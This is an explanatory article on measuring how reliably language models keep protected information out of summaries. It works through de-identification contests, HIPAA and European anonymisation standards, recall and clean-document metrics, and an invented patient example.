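# How reliably language models write summaries that leak nothing they were told to protect

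## What does it mean for a summary to leak nothing?

People who ask a large language model to summarize a confidential document, such as a medical note or a legal file, often want part of it left out, such as names, dates or a fact the reader shouldn't know. A protected item is any piece of information the model is told to leave out. A leak is a protected item that a reader can recover from the output, either because the output states it or because the reader can infer it.

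Medicine has dealt with this problem the longest. Before hospitals share notes with researchers, they usually have to de-identify them, which means removing the identifying details and leaving the rest of the text in place. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) traces the software for this back to 2004. Much of the vocabulary for talking about leaks and the legal standards come from work on de-identification.

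### One record, three outputs

Suppose a hospital holds this note about an invented patient:

> Maria Keller, 43. Record no. 204417. Admitted to St Anne's Hospital on 3 March with pain in both legs. Biopsy: Erdheim-Chester disease. Ms Keller is the only vet on her small island. She plans to sell the practice and has not told her staff.

Erdheim-Chester disease is a very rare illness. The hospital wants to pass the case on, and it decides to protect five items: the name, the record number, the hospital, the admission date and the plan to sell. Ordinary de-identification software would black out the identifiers:

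> ████, 43. Record no. ████. Admitted to ████ on ████ with pain in both legs. Biopsy: Erdheim-Chester disease. ████ is the only vet on her small island. She plans to sell the practice and has not told her staff.

A stranger who reads this text learns that a 43-year-old woman has a rare disease, and would have to do some searching to learn more. A neighbour on the island can recognise Maria Keller without searching, and so learns what is wrong with her, because few women of 43 are the only vet on an island and have just gone into hospital. A colleague, such as the nurse at her practice, also recognises her and learns about the sale, which Keller was keeping from her staff in particular. The software left the sentence about the sale unchanged because a plan to sell a business identifies nobody.

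The software could instead put a surrogate, a realistic invented value, in place of each identifier:

> Helen Marsh, 43. Record no. 871530. Admitted to Northfield Hospital on 19 April with pain in both legs. Biopsy: Erdheim-Chester disease. Ms Marsh is the only vet on her small island. She plans to sell the practice and has not told her staff.

Surrogates make the stranger's task harder. If the software had missed "St Anne's" in the blacked-out version, it would have been the only name left and obviously real. Among surrogates it looks like any other name. Readers cannot tell which identifiers are genuine, which Ford and colleagues consider the method's main benefit. Surrogates barely hinder the neighbour and the nurse, who recognise Keller by her job, her age and her absence, because a false name does not change any of those.

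A language model asked for a two-sentence summary without the five protected items might write:

> A woman in her forties, the sole vet in a small island community, has Erdheim-Chester disease. She is arranging for her practice to carry on without her.

None of the five items appears in this output, and for the stranger it is the safest of the three. But the neighbour can still work out the name, which was a protected item, so the summary leaks it by the definition above. The nurse can also work out the name, and can then easily infer the sale from the second sentence, even though the model avoided the word "sell".

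### Kinds of protected information

A direct identifier identifies one person by itself. Keller's full name does this, at least on her island, and her record number does it for anyone with access to the hospital's files. A quasi-identifier identifies a person only in combination with other details. Keller's age, occupation and diagnosis are quasi-identifiers. So are the hospital and the date, since St Anne's presumably admitted other people on 3 March.

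How much a combination of details reveals depends heavily on how precise the details are. De-identification guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a postal code uniquely identify about 0.04% of US residents. It also cites an estimate that full date of birth, sex and all five digits uniquely identify more than half.

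Those figures come from structured data. Free text is harder to protect because any detail a doctor chose to write down could identify the patient. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. That detail is unlikely to have its own database column or appear on a list of identifiers.

Some protected facts, such as the plan to sell, identify nobody. Outside medicine, facts like a price, a pending lawsuit or the reason somebody resigned may be most of what a client wants kept quiet. De-identification software is not designed to detect them. To protect such a fact, a model must understand it and recognize when another sentence implies it.

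The same detail can also be both identifying and private. Erdheim-Chester disease helps to identify Keller, and it is also what a neighbour who identified her by other means would learn about her. Removing the diagnosis would protect her in both cases, but a summary of a medical case is not much use to a doctor without it.

### Recall, precision and F1

Developers score de-identification software against a gold standard, a copy of the notes in which people have marked every identifier they could find. Recall is the share of the marked identifiers that the software removed, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were marked identifiers.

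The annotators have marked ten identifiers in Keller's whole file, which is several pages long. The software blacks out twelve passages. Nine are marked identifiers (true positives), and the other three are instances of "Erdheim-Chester", which the software misclassified as a surname (false positives). It missed one identifier, a "Ms Keller" near the end (a false negative).

- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90
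- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.35 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it falls sharply if either is poor. Software therefore cannot get a good F1 by blacking out everything or almost nothing.

A miss does more harm than a false alarm. The one miss in Keller's file reveals her name to every reader, even though recall is 90%. The three false alarms deleted her diagnosis, which inconveniences the researcher but does not harm her. For this reason, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) treat recall as the main measure of safety in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, a study of cancer notes at Texas Children's Hospital. Since F1 weights the two errors equally, they also report F2, a variant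 that gives recall more weight. Keller's file would have an F2 of about 0.87.

These measures suit an edited copy of a note better than a summary. Palacios and colleagues count an identifier as removed when its text is absent from the output, and as missed when an exact search still finds it or the software has masked only part of it. They also count any output shorter than half the note as having missed every identifier, so a short summary of a long file would score zero, however carefully it was written. The two-sentence summary of Keller's note is just long enough to avoid that rule, and it gets perfect recall because a search for any of the five protected items finds nothing. Precision doesn't suit summaries either, because a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose and doesn't mark what it omits. Retention, the share of the information meant to be kept that survives, is a more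 useful figure to report alongside recall.

The gold standard also determines what can count as a miss. If no annotator marked "the only vet on her small island", a system that leaves the phrase in is not penalized, while one that rightly removes it is penalized for a false positive. Ford and colleagues note that developers can count documents with at least one miss instead of counting individual misses, and researchers have since built other measures of leakage. All of these measures still depend on somebody deciding what to protect.

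### The American rule: a list or an expert

In the United States, the law partly makes that decision. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its Privacy Rule govern what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify one. The rule no longer restricts the use or disclosure of a record once a hospital has de-identified it, which the hospital can do in two ways.

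Safe Harbor lists 18 categories of information to remove. They include names, all places smaller than a state, and all dates more specific than a year that relate directly to the patient. They also include telephone and fax numbers; email and internet addresses; social security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; fingerprints and voiceprints; and full-face photographs. The last category is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The list covers the same details about the patient's relatives, employers and household. HHS also rules out parts of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a social security number.

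Sex, race, diagnosis and occupation are not among the 18 categories, so they may stay. Ages up to 89, the year and the state may also stay, as may the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. A hospital may leave in the doctors' names. Keller's note would therefore lose her name, her record number and the day and month of her admission, but could keep the fact that a 43-year-old woman has Erdheim-Chester disease.

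The vet is a harder case because Safe Harbor does more than list specific identifiers. Its catch-all category covers unique characteristics, and HHS gives the occupation "current President of State University" as an example. Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information. HHS applies this condition to a former university president, a relative of the person receiving the data, and a woman who gave birth to so many children at once that newspapers covered it. The only vet on a small island seems very similar to the university president, so a hospital that read Keller's note with these examples in mind ought to remove the phrase.

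But the second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since actual knowledge means "clear and direct knowledge". A hospital does not have it just because it has read studies in which researchers re-identified patients. HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has such skills, because Safe Harbor was meant to give hospitals a simple method. HHS also allows "Newark, NJ" to remain in intake notes if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address or the place where the patient crashed a car.

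The catch-all also works only for someone who recognises what falls into it. Palacios and colleagues describe identifiers that mean something only locally, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the name of a building, or a four-digit pager number. They argue that the catch-all covers these because a named facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child even after every ordinary identifier is removed. A language model or a newly hired temp whose instructions contain only the 18 categories has no way of knowing that "TCH" is covered.

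The other route, Expert Determination, relies on an expert's judgment instead of a list. Someone with suitable statistical training must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient by combining the text with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" because the same data can be harmless in one setting and risky in another. It suggests considering whether each detail stays constant for the patient, whether it also appears in an outside source that names people, and how far it sets the patient apart. Keller's occupation scores high on all three, given that a vet's practice presumably has a website, and her leg pain scores low.

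An expert who finds the risk too high can suppress a detail, make it more general, or alter it slightly. One common target is k-anonymity, which requires every released record to fit at least *k* people. HHS prescribes no value for *k*. "The only vet on her small island" fits just one person on that island, so *k* is 1. A summarizing model routinely generalizes details without being asked. Changing "43" to "a woman in her forties" offers real protection, but it does very little for Keller if the summary still calls her the only vet on the island.

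Even when a hospital follows either method correctly, some risk remains, which HHS describes as very small but "not zero".

### The European and British tests: what could a reader do?

European law has no counterpart to the 18 categories. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable person, so the test depends on what "identifiable" means. The most recent official interpretation is the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body responsible for consistent application of the regulation. The board adopted the draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the consultation ran until 30 October, with a final version to follow. None had appeared by early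 December 2026.

The draft offers three criteria, and data that meets all of them counts as anonymous.

No Record Isolation means that no combination of attributes in the data belongs to only one individual. The EDPB illustrates this with a camera over a street. Many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, so that combination identifies them even without a name.

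According to Sidley, No Linkage means that nobody could join a record to other available information in a way that would allow identification, even through a probable match. Someone could identify Keller this way using a public register of vets.

No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful conclusion bears on that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. Someone may guess from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the guess uses no information about Connor. For harder cases, the EDPB proposes producing the data again without the person's record and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Without Keller's record there would be no summary, and the nurse would have no reason to think that the practice was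 for sale.

It is hard to see how a summary of one patient's note could meet the first criterion, since a single record is already isolated. But failing a criterion only leads to further analysis of whether anyone could really identify the person, and the summary can still be anonymous if the chance is "insignificant". The answer can depend on the reader. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues, neighbours, journalists, rogue employees and criminals among the people who may need to be considered. It also warns against assuming that a reader lacks the motive. Yet in one of its worked examples, a research institute leaves people who know the patients out of the assessment because they are extremely unlikely ever to see the data. Keller's summary might therefore be anonymous in a locked research database on the mainland but personal data in the island newsletter.

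In the draft, the EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of re-identification, so a text that is safe today may not stay safe. It also treats a contractual promise not to identify anyone as a supplement to technical protection, and gives it less weight than a legal prohibition.

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tells organisations to apply a similar test, called the "motivated intruder" test. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify somebody in the data, and may be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. They can use the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots, and are willing to ask around or advertise for information. If such a person would probably succeed, the data is not anonymous. The guidance has been under review since a new data law took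 effect in June 2025, so the details may change.

Under the test, a stranger can find out some of what a neighbour already knows. A stranger who reads about the sole vet in a small island community can look up islands with one vet, then telephone someone who lives there. The ICO also considers people who start with private knowledge, such as an employee who realises that an absence statistic refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave. But it does not count an educated guess as identification, even if the guess is right, and it does not expect organisations to guard against purely hypothetical risks. If the summary had read only "a woman in her forties who works with animals", the neighbour might have thought of Keller but could not have been sure.

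A hospital that uses Safe Harbor has to examine the text and its own knowledge. Unlike Expert Determination and the two European tests, Safe Harbor does not require it to investigate what a reader could find out. Suppose the hospital removes the vet and the island from Keller's summary and releases this: "A 43-year-old woman who owns a small business has Erdheim-Chester disease and is planning to sell up." The summary passes because it contains nothing from the 18 categories and the hospital knows of no reader who could identify her from it. But so few people have the disease that anyone who has heard that Maria Keller has it will recognise her and learn that she plans to sell her practice.

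## What standard did clinical de-identification set?

Clinical de-identification took its working standard from contests. No regulator or ethics committee appears to have fixed the share of identifiers that software must remove before a hospital may release its notes. American researchers ran three contests on English-language hospital notes, in 2006, 2014 and 2016, and developers have measured new systems against the winners' scores ever since. Other organisers held similar contests in Japanese in 2012 and in Spanish in 2019 (MEDDOCAN).

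Before the contests, developers evaluated their own programs. Latanya Sweeney's Scrub, published in 1996, found 99–100% of the identifiers in her own test set. But *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* notes that neither the program's false positive rate nor details of the test set are available.

Independent tests were hard to arrange because developers needed real notes to build good software, and hospitals could not hand over real notes until somebody had de-identified them. Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits (2007) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification*.

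### How a contest works

Uzuner and colleagues solved the problem by carefully de-identifying one set of notes and letting everyone use it. They ran the 2006 contest for i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They used 889 discharge summaries from Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group. A program first marked the likely identifiers, then three annotators went through every record in turn, correcting the marks and discussing any disagreements.

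The organisers next replaced every marked identifier with a surrogate. If John Smith became Jane Doe, J. Smith became J. Doe throughout the record. They moved all the dates in a record by the same number of days, so a reader could still see how long a patient had stayed. Seven teams built their systems with 669 of the records, in which the identifiers were marked. They then ran the systems on the other 220, and the organisers compared the output with the gold standard.

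The organisers deliberately made some of the surrogates difficult. They shuffled syllables to invent names like "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital", so that no system could succeed just by looking names up in a dictionary. They also named some patients and doctors after diseases and treatments. A system that deletes every "Huntington" to protect patients with that name will also delete mentions of Huntington's disease.

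Most of the systems read a note word by word and decided whether each word belonged to an identifier. Some relied on hand-written rules, such as treating three digits, a hyphen and four more digits as a telephone number. Others learned from the marked records, for example that a capitalised word after "Dr" is usually a name. The best entries in 2006 combined the two by feeding the rules into a statistical model. The only entry that used rules alone generally did worse than the rest.

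Recall varied more between systems than precision did. Pattern matches are rarely wrong, but patterns miss some identifiers because doctors don't write in fixed formats. Systems missed telephone extensions such as "x549" and some ordinary dates such as "9/10", which in a medical note can also be a measurement.

### What counts as finding an identifier

Scores from different contests are hard to compare because the organisers had to decide what to do about near misses. Suppose that a system looks for three identifiers in Maria Keller's note: "Maria Keller", "St Anne's Hospital" and "3 March". It marks "Keller" as a name but overlooks "Maria". It marks the whole of "St Anne's Hospital", but as a city. It gets the date right. The same output can then have any of four recall scores:

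| Scoring rule | What counts as found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The exact words, in the right category | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Full cover | Every word of the identifier, in any category | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Word by word | Each word separately, in any category | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Partial overlap | Any part of the identifier, in any category | 3 of 3 (100%) |

The second rule makes the most sense for privacy. Mislabeling a hospital as a city does no harm if the system removes the name anyway, but leaving half of a person's name can be enough to identify them. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing* (Heider and Meystre, 2024) includes full cover among its measures because a partial match may still leak something. The contests used other rules for their headline scores, scoring word by word in 2006 and requiring strict matches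 in 2014.

The choice of scoring method can change a score by more than the difference between a good system and a mediocre one. Chomutare's *Clinical Notes De-Identification* includes a table of later results in which a system from 2019 has an F1 of 0.987 word by word, and one from 2020 has 0.959 under strict matching. Because the scoring methods differ, those figures do not show that the newer system was worse.

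### The three contests

The 2006 figures below come from Uzuner and colleagues, and the 2014 figures come from *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The 2016 figures come from Heider and Meystre and from *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018), which also gives the scores on HIPAA's categories alone.

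| Contest | Notes | Training / test | Best F1 | Best F1, HIPAA categories only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i2b2 2006 | 889 discharge summaries | 669 / 220 | above 0.98, word by word | not scored separately |
| i2b2/UTHealth 2014 | 1,304 records of 296 diabetic patients | 790 / 514 | 0.936, strict | 0.957 |
| CEGS N-GRID 2016 | 1,000 psychiatric notes | about 600 / 400 | 0.914, whole identifiers | 0.929 |

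The 2006 contest used the six HIPAA categories that appeared in its notes and added two more, doctors and hospitals. The leading systems had a recall above 95%, but they did much worse on places. Even the best system for that category missed 38 of the 119 places in the test set entirely. This barely affected its overall score, since the test set contained more than 5,000 identifiers, nearly 2,000 of them dates.

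In 2014 the organisers widened the list to include professions, states, countries and ages under 90, all of which Safe Harbor generally lets a hospital keep. They did this because the new corpus had several records for most patients, written over time, and details that are harmless in one record can identify a person when combined with details from others. Under the 2014 scheme, annotators would have marked "vet" in Keller's note.

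The systems would quite possibly have missed Keller's profession, the kind of detail that identifies her to her neighbours. Yogarajan and colleagues describe five of the leading entries, and none had an F1 above 0.69 for professions, their weakest category, although the best reached 0.94 or more for dates and ages. Professions are harder to detect because they can be any of thousands of ordinary words, while dates have recognisable formats, and the training set contained only 234 examples of professions.

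The winner in 2014 had a precision of 96.45% and a recall of 90.92%, which gives an F1 of 0.936. The organisers, Stubbs and Uzuner (2015), report a top F1 of 0.964, perhaps because they used a looser matching rule. The test set held 11,462 identifiers, so the winner failed on about 1,040 of them, or two per record. Not all of those would have leaked. According to Yogarajan and colleagues, the winning team counted 1,161 errors of all kinds, and in 69.7% of them the system had missed an identifier entirely. That is roughly 800 identifiers, or 7% of those in the test set. In most of the other errors, the system had put an identifier in the wrong category or marked only part of it.

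A single recall figure also doesn't show which identifiers the system missed. The contest counted each one equally, and dates made up 4,980 of the 11,462, while patients' names made up only 879. A system that removed every identifier except patients' names would have scored 92% for recall, higher than the winner. No real system failed in that way, and names were among the categories that the winner handled best.

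Results on the 2014 notes kept improving after the contest. Zhao and colleagues combined a neural network, an older statistical model and a set of automatically learned rules, and reached an F1 of 0.968 under strict matching. Recall was 95.41%, so the system still failed on about one identifier in 22.

The 2016 contest was harder because psychiatric notes are long and full of personal detail. The best F1 was lower than in 2014, even though neural networks had come into use since then, and the tenth-best team scored only 0.718.

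### How well people do

People also miss identifiers when they de-identify notes by hand. Stubbs and Uzuner compared their individual annotators with the final gold standard for the 2014 corpus and found an average F1 of 0.927, scored word by word. If misses and false alarms were about equally common, the average annotator missed roughly 7% of the words that should have been removed. That is close to the share of identifiers that the winning system missed, though the scoring rules differ too much for an exact comparison. Uzuner and colleagues had already noted in 2007 that software did at least as well as people in some studies.

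Stubbs and Uzuner therefore had two annotators mark each record separately and an arbiter settle their disagreements, followed by further rounds of checking and proofreading. If the two annotators' mistakes were independent, both would overlook the same word about 0.5% of the time (0.073 × 0.073). The real figure is presumably higher, because an obscure abbreviation or a misspelt name is hard for everyone. Yogarajan and colleagues doubt that most institutions could afford such a process, which is the main argument for using software.

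Annotators' errors also affect the software's scores. One team in the 2016 contest traced some of its supposed false alarms to identifiers that the annotators had failed to mark. A few such mistakes hardly matter when a system's recall is 80%, but at 98% or 99% they can be as common as the system's own misses. A higher score may then only mean that the system matches the annotators' labels more closely.

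### Did anyone agree on a threshold?

The closest thing to an agreed threshold is 95%, which Yogarajan and colleagues describe as a rule of thumb for acceptable accuracy, reasoning that perfection is impossible. The figure was not calculated from how many patients someone could identify at that level, and it is unclear whether "accuracy" means recall or F1.

The standard is also less strict than it sounds. A system with 95% recall on the 2014 test set would miss about 570 identifiers in 514 records, an average of more than one per record. The missed identifiers would be spread unevenly, so some records would have none.

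In 2007, Uzuner and colleagues asked "how good is good enough?" but could not give a number. They knew of no strict criteria that institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, applied before allowing notes to be released. A popular solution was for the recipient to sign a contract promising not to re-identify anyone. Software then only had to reduce the risk that a researcher would come across a name by accident. For that purpose 95% may well be adequate, but it was not meant to make notes safe to publish.

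Scaiano (2016) proposes setting a threshold on the risk to patients instead of on recall. The method estimates the probability that somebody could re-identify a patient from the identifiers the software misses, with separate limits for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers. The limit for direct identifiers follows earlier practice, and the limit for quasi-identifiers depends on who will receive the data. In Scaiano's test, the mean probability was 0.0074 for direct identifiers and 0.0022 for quasi-identifiers, both below their limits.

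This approach is much closer to the legal standard, since Expert Determination requires a "very small" risk of identification and does not mention recall. The approach also avoids treating a missed surname and a missed blood test date as equally serious. But its result depends on assumptions about what a reader knows and how hard they will try to identify the patient, whereas anyone with a gold standard can calculate recall.

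### Hiding in plain sight

Surrogates are another way to compensate for imperfect recall. The contest organisers used them to keep the notes readable for the teams, but they also disguise any identifiers the software misses, as in Keller's note. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight".

The benefit is easy to express as a formula:

share of identifiers exposed = (1 − recall) × share of missed identifiers that a reader recognises as real

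Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013), in *Hiding in plain sight*, estimated that surrogates could raise the effective de-identification rate above 99% for systems with 94–98% recall, if their results generalised. Early studies suggested that surrogates cut the risk from missed identifiers about tenfold. On that assumption, a system with 95% recall exposes 5% × 0.1 = 0.5% of the identifiers, for an effective rate of 99.5%. Carrell and colleagues called for more rigorous tests before anyone relied on the method.

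In one such test, four readers received two sets of 100 documents from two health care settings. An ordinary machine-learning system had found most of the identifiers, and the researchers had replaced those with surrogates. The readers tried to pick out the real identifiers that the system had missed. Two of them worked at the institution that the notes came from and might have recognised local names, and the other two were outsiders. On average, the readers found 26.8% of the leaked identifiers, and only about 37% of their guesses were right.

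Surrogates hid nearly three-quarters of the leaks from people who were actively looking for them. That is a real benefit, but far less than a tenfold reduction. If readers recognise 26.8% of the identifiers a system misses, a system with 95% recall exposes 1.3% of all identifiers, for an effective recall of 98.7%. To get above 99%, a system would need a recall of at least 96.3% before adding surrogates. However, the readers could not tell which of their guesses were correct, so someone trying to expose a patient would have been wrong nearly two times out of three.

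Attackers may also use software instead of reading by eye. *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away* (2019) examines an attacker who obtains a shared set of 800 clinic notes and mounts a "parrot attack" on the surrogates. The 26.8% figure provides little evidence of how well surrogates withstand software.

The method also depends on realistic surrogates. A real "Boston" would have stood out among the invented place names in the 2006 contest. A summary that leaves names out has no surrogates to hide a name that slips through.

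### Outside the contests

In each contest, the teams trained their systems on notes from the same source as the test notes. Uzuner and colleagues warned in 2007 that the scores might not carry over to other hospitals. Their records nearly always referred to patients as "Mr. Smith" or "Ms. Jane Doe" and never as "Bill", so a system could do well by looking for the title. A demonstration program they had built on similar methods did well on the test data but had "occasional serious lapses" when volunteers typed in their own examples.

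The organisers of the 2016 contest had teams run their existing systems on a new corpus of psychiatric notes before giving them any such notes to train on. The best F1 was 0.799, the fifth-best team scored 0.527 and the seventh 0.186. After the teams trained on psychiatric notes, the best score rose to 0.914. The 2014 and 2016 notes both came from Partners HealthCare, so a different kind of note was enough to lower performance even within the same hospital group.

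A hospital without annotated notes of its own faces the same problem when it downloads a ready-made system. Heider and Meystre ran six such systems, without retraining, on the notes from all three contests and on 728 notes from the Medical University of South Carolina. On average across the four collections, CliniDeID found 95.9% of names, the National Library of Medicine's Scrubber 88.1%, MIST 66.9%, and a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 48.8%. No system was best for every collection and every kind of identifier.

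Most developers never measured this loss. *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* reports that most earlier research trained and tested on notes from a single institution. Retraining on local notes recovers much of the lost accuracy. At University of Florida Health, even a small number of local notes brought a significant improvement, and the gains became marginal beyond about 700. But somebody first has to mark every identifier in those notes, which is the expensive work the software was supposed to replace.

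Experts repeatedly checked the contest corpora and replaced every identifier they found with a surrogate. The 2016 corpus is nevertheless no longer available, and Heider and Meystre report that it was withdrawn because of privacy concerns. Psychiatric notes like those it contained may be especially hard to protect this way, since they describe a patient's family, work and history at length, and changing the name leaves those details intact. Researchers can still obtain the 2006 and 2014 corpora if they sign a data use agreement.

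## How should leakage in a summary be measured?

De-identification software returns the same note with some words removed or replaced, so a checker can look where each identifier stood and see whether it is still there. A summary has no fixed set of passages to check, because the model writes new sentences and may turn "43" into "in her forties".

Recall also overstates how well a summary protects information, because a summary leaves most things out anyway. Suppose Maria Keller's full file contains 100 identifiers, and a model's two-sentence summary includes only her name. The model has left out 99 of the 100, so its recall is 99%, yet every reader knows who the patient is. A model with no instructions about privacy would probably score above 90% too, since two sentences have little room for identifiers.

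It is more useful to count the summaries that leak anything at all, and to test what a reader could work out from them.

### Counting words and counting summaries

Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, had models summarize hospital records and refugee court cases into which they had put invented personal details. They used three measures of leakage:

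- Private token ratio = private tokens leaked in the summary / private tokens in the source. A token is a word or part of a word.
- Leaked documents ratio = summaries with at least one leaked token / all documents in the test set. The clean-document rate is one minus this figure.
- True positive rate = how often a personal detail in the source also appears in the summary. Hughes and colleagues report it separately for names, dates, locations, gender and race.

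The name "true positive rate" is confusing because a true positive here is an identifier that got through into the summary, so a low rate is good. In de-identification, the term refers to an identifier that the software caught, and a high rate is good.

The measures can give very different impressions of the same output. Suppose a model summarizes 100 records with 40 private tokens each, and the patient's surname appears in ten of the summaries. The private token ratio is 10 / 4,000, or 0.25%. The leaked documents ratio is 10%, and only this figure shows that ten patients were exposed. The private token ratio also falls whenever the source gets longer, even if the summary stays the same.

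A summary containing "she" can count the same as one containing a surname in the leaked documents ratio, so the ratio needs a breakdown by type of detail beside it.

Models also invent personal details. An invented name is an error and could point to the wrong person, but it is not a leak. A checker who reads only the summary cannot tell an invented name from a real one, so Hughes and colleagues asked their human annotators separately whether each detail came from the source.

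### Testing what a reader can infer

None of these counts would catch the second sentence of Keller's summary, "She is arranging for her practice to carry on without her", from which the nurse can infer the sale. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of invented private records, tests for inferences as well as words. It tests edited records, but its method would also work on summaries because it does not depend on where information appeared in the source. For Keller's plan to sell, the method's three steps might go as follows.

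A program first searches the summary for the exact protected value, here "sell the practice". A match would be a direct leak. The summary does not contain the phrase, so the test continues.

A second language model, the evaluator, then reads only the summary and has to guess Keller's plans for the practice, even if the summary does not state them. A guess that matches the protected value word for word is an inference leak. The guess "find someone to take over", for example, does not match.

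Finally, the evaluator makes the same guess from the original note and judges which of its two guesses is closer to the truth. If the guess from the summary is at least as close, the summary has a proximity leak. Here the evaluator would guess "sell the practice" from the original. That guess is closer, so the summary passes.

The nurse would still have learned about the sale. The proximity test passes any output that is a little vaguer than the source, but vagueness protects Keller only if it leaves the reader in real doubt. The evaluator also lacks local knowledge, so it could not name the only vet on a small island and would pass a summary that identifies her to all her neighbours.

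The test can also be too harsh because it counts a correct guess as a leak. An evaluator asked for a patient's sex will be right about half the time without reading anything. The EDPB avoids this problem in its draft guidelines by asking whether the conclusion would still follow without the person's record.

A record passes only if none of its protected items leaks by any of the three routes. Kim and colleagues also specify facts that the output must keep, and report the share of records that meet both conditions. Without the second condition, a model could get a perfect score by returning an empty output.

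### From recall to clean documents

Developers usually publish recall, so it is useful to be able to convert it into a clean-document rate. Suppose a record contains *n* protected items, and a system removes each of them with probability *r*, independently of the others. It removes two particular items with probability *r* × *r*, and all of them with probability

clean-document rate = *r*^*n*

The 2014 contest's test set had 11,462 identifiers in 514 records, or about 22 per record. For a record of that size, the formula gives:

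| Recall | Clean records |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 32% |
| 97% | 51% |
| 99% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A system that meets the 95% rule of thumb would therefore leave at least one identifier in two records out of three. For 95% of the records to have none left, recall would have to be about 99.8%, or one miss in roughly 430 identifiers.

In practice, misses are not independent. If a note spells Keller's name "Kellar" throughout, a system that misses it once will probably miss it every time. When misses cluster like this, the same number of them falls in fewer records, so more records are clean than the formula predicts, and the others leak more.

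The same recall can leave very different shares of records clean. At 97% recall, a system would miss about 344 identifiers in the 2014 test set. If each miss fell in a different record, only 33% of the records would be clean. If the system missed every identifier in some records and none in the others, about 97% would be clean.

In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of clustering among misses by running a rule-based program on the notes from the 2006 contest. If misses had been independent, about 47% of the records would have leaked two or more quasi-identifiers. The actual figure was 37%, so assuming independence overestimated the leakage, but not drastically.

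They also calculated "all-or-nothing recall", which is the clean-document rate among records that contain a given kind of identifier. For direct identifiers, the program had an ordinary recall of 80% and an all-or-nothing recall of 19%. The contest's odd invented names may have made the program look worse than it would on real notes, but they aren't the only reason for the gap between the two measures, since a record with many identifiers gives a system many chances to miss one.

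The formula is less useful for summaries because the chance that an item stays out depends heavily on the item. A model is much more likely to repeat the patient's name than a fax number from page six. An average over all items hides this difference, so counting the summaries that leak nothing is better.

### Which documents to count

Even a direct count of leaks should be reported as a share of the texts that contained something to leak. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) trained a model to black out names in reports to the Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected side effects of medicines and vaccines in the UK. They tested it on 5,042 reports, of which only 71 contained a name. In 13 of those 71, the model missed at least part of a name.

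A co-author who is an expert in the field then judged how much harm each leak could do. The leaked name would probably identify someone by itself in one report, and in combination with other details in two more. In the remaining ten, it probably would not identify anyone.

| What counts as a failure | Reports | Share of the 71 with names | Share of all 5,042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of a name leaked | 13 | 18% | 0.26% |
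| The leak could identify someone, alone or with other details | 3 | 4.2% | 0.06% |
| The leak could identify someone by itself | 1 | 1.4% | 0.02% |

All six percentages describe the same output, and the largest is more than 900 times the smallest. An agency deciding whether to share this whole collection would reasonably use the right-hand column. A hospital that wants to use the same model on its own notes should look at the 18%, because nearly every hospital note contains a name. The other 4,971 reports can't be used to measure how well the model removes names, because they contain none.

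Choosing between the rows is harder. A leaked pair of initials is clearly less serious than a full name, and three of the 13 leaks may not have been names (one was like "Person A"). But the lower rows rest on one person's opinion of what a reader could find out. Meldau and colleagues give the counts for every row, so readers can choose for themselves.

The main measure should be the percentage of summaries that leak the protected item, counting only those whose sources contained it. Sources without the item give the model nothing to leak, so including many of them can make any model look safe.

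### What a clean sample proves

In one check by Hughes and colleagues, human annotators found no leaks in 100 summaries by the model DeepSeek-Chat. That does not mean that the model never leaks. If it leaks in a share *p* of summaries, the chance that 100 summaries in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

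*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

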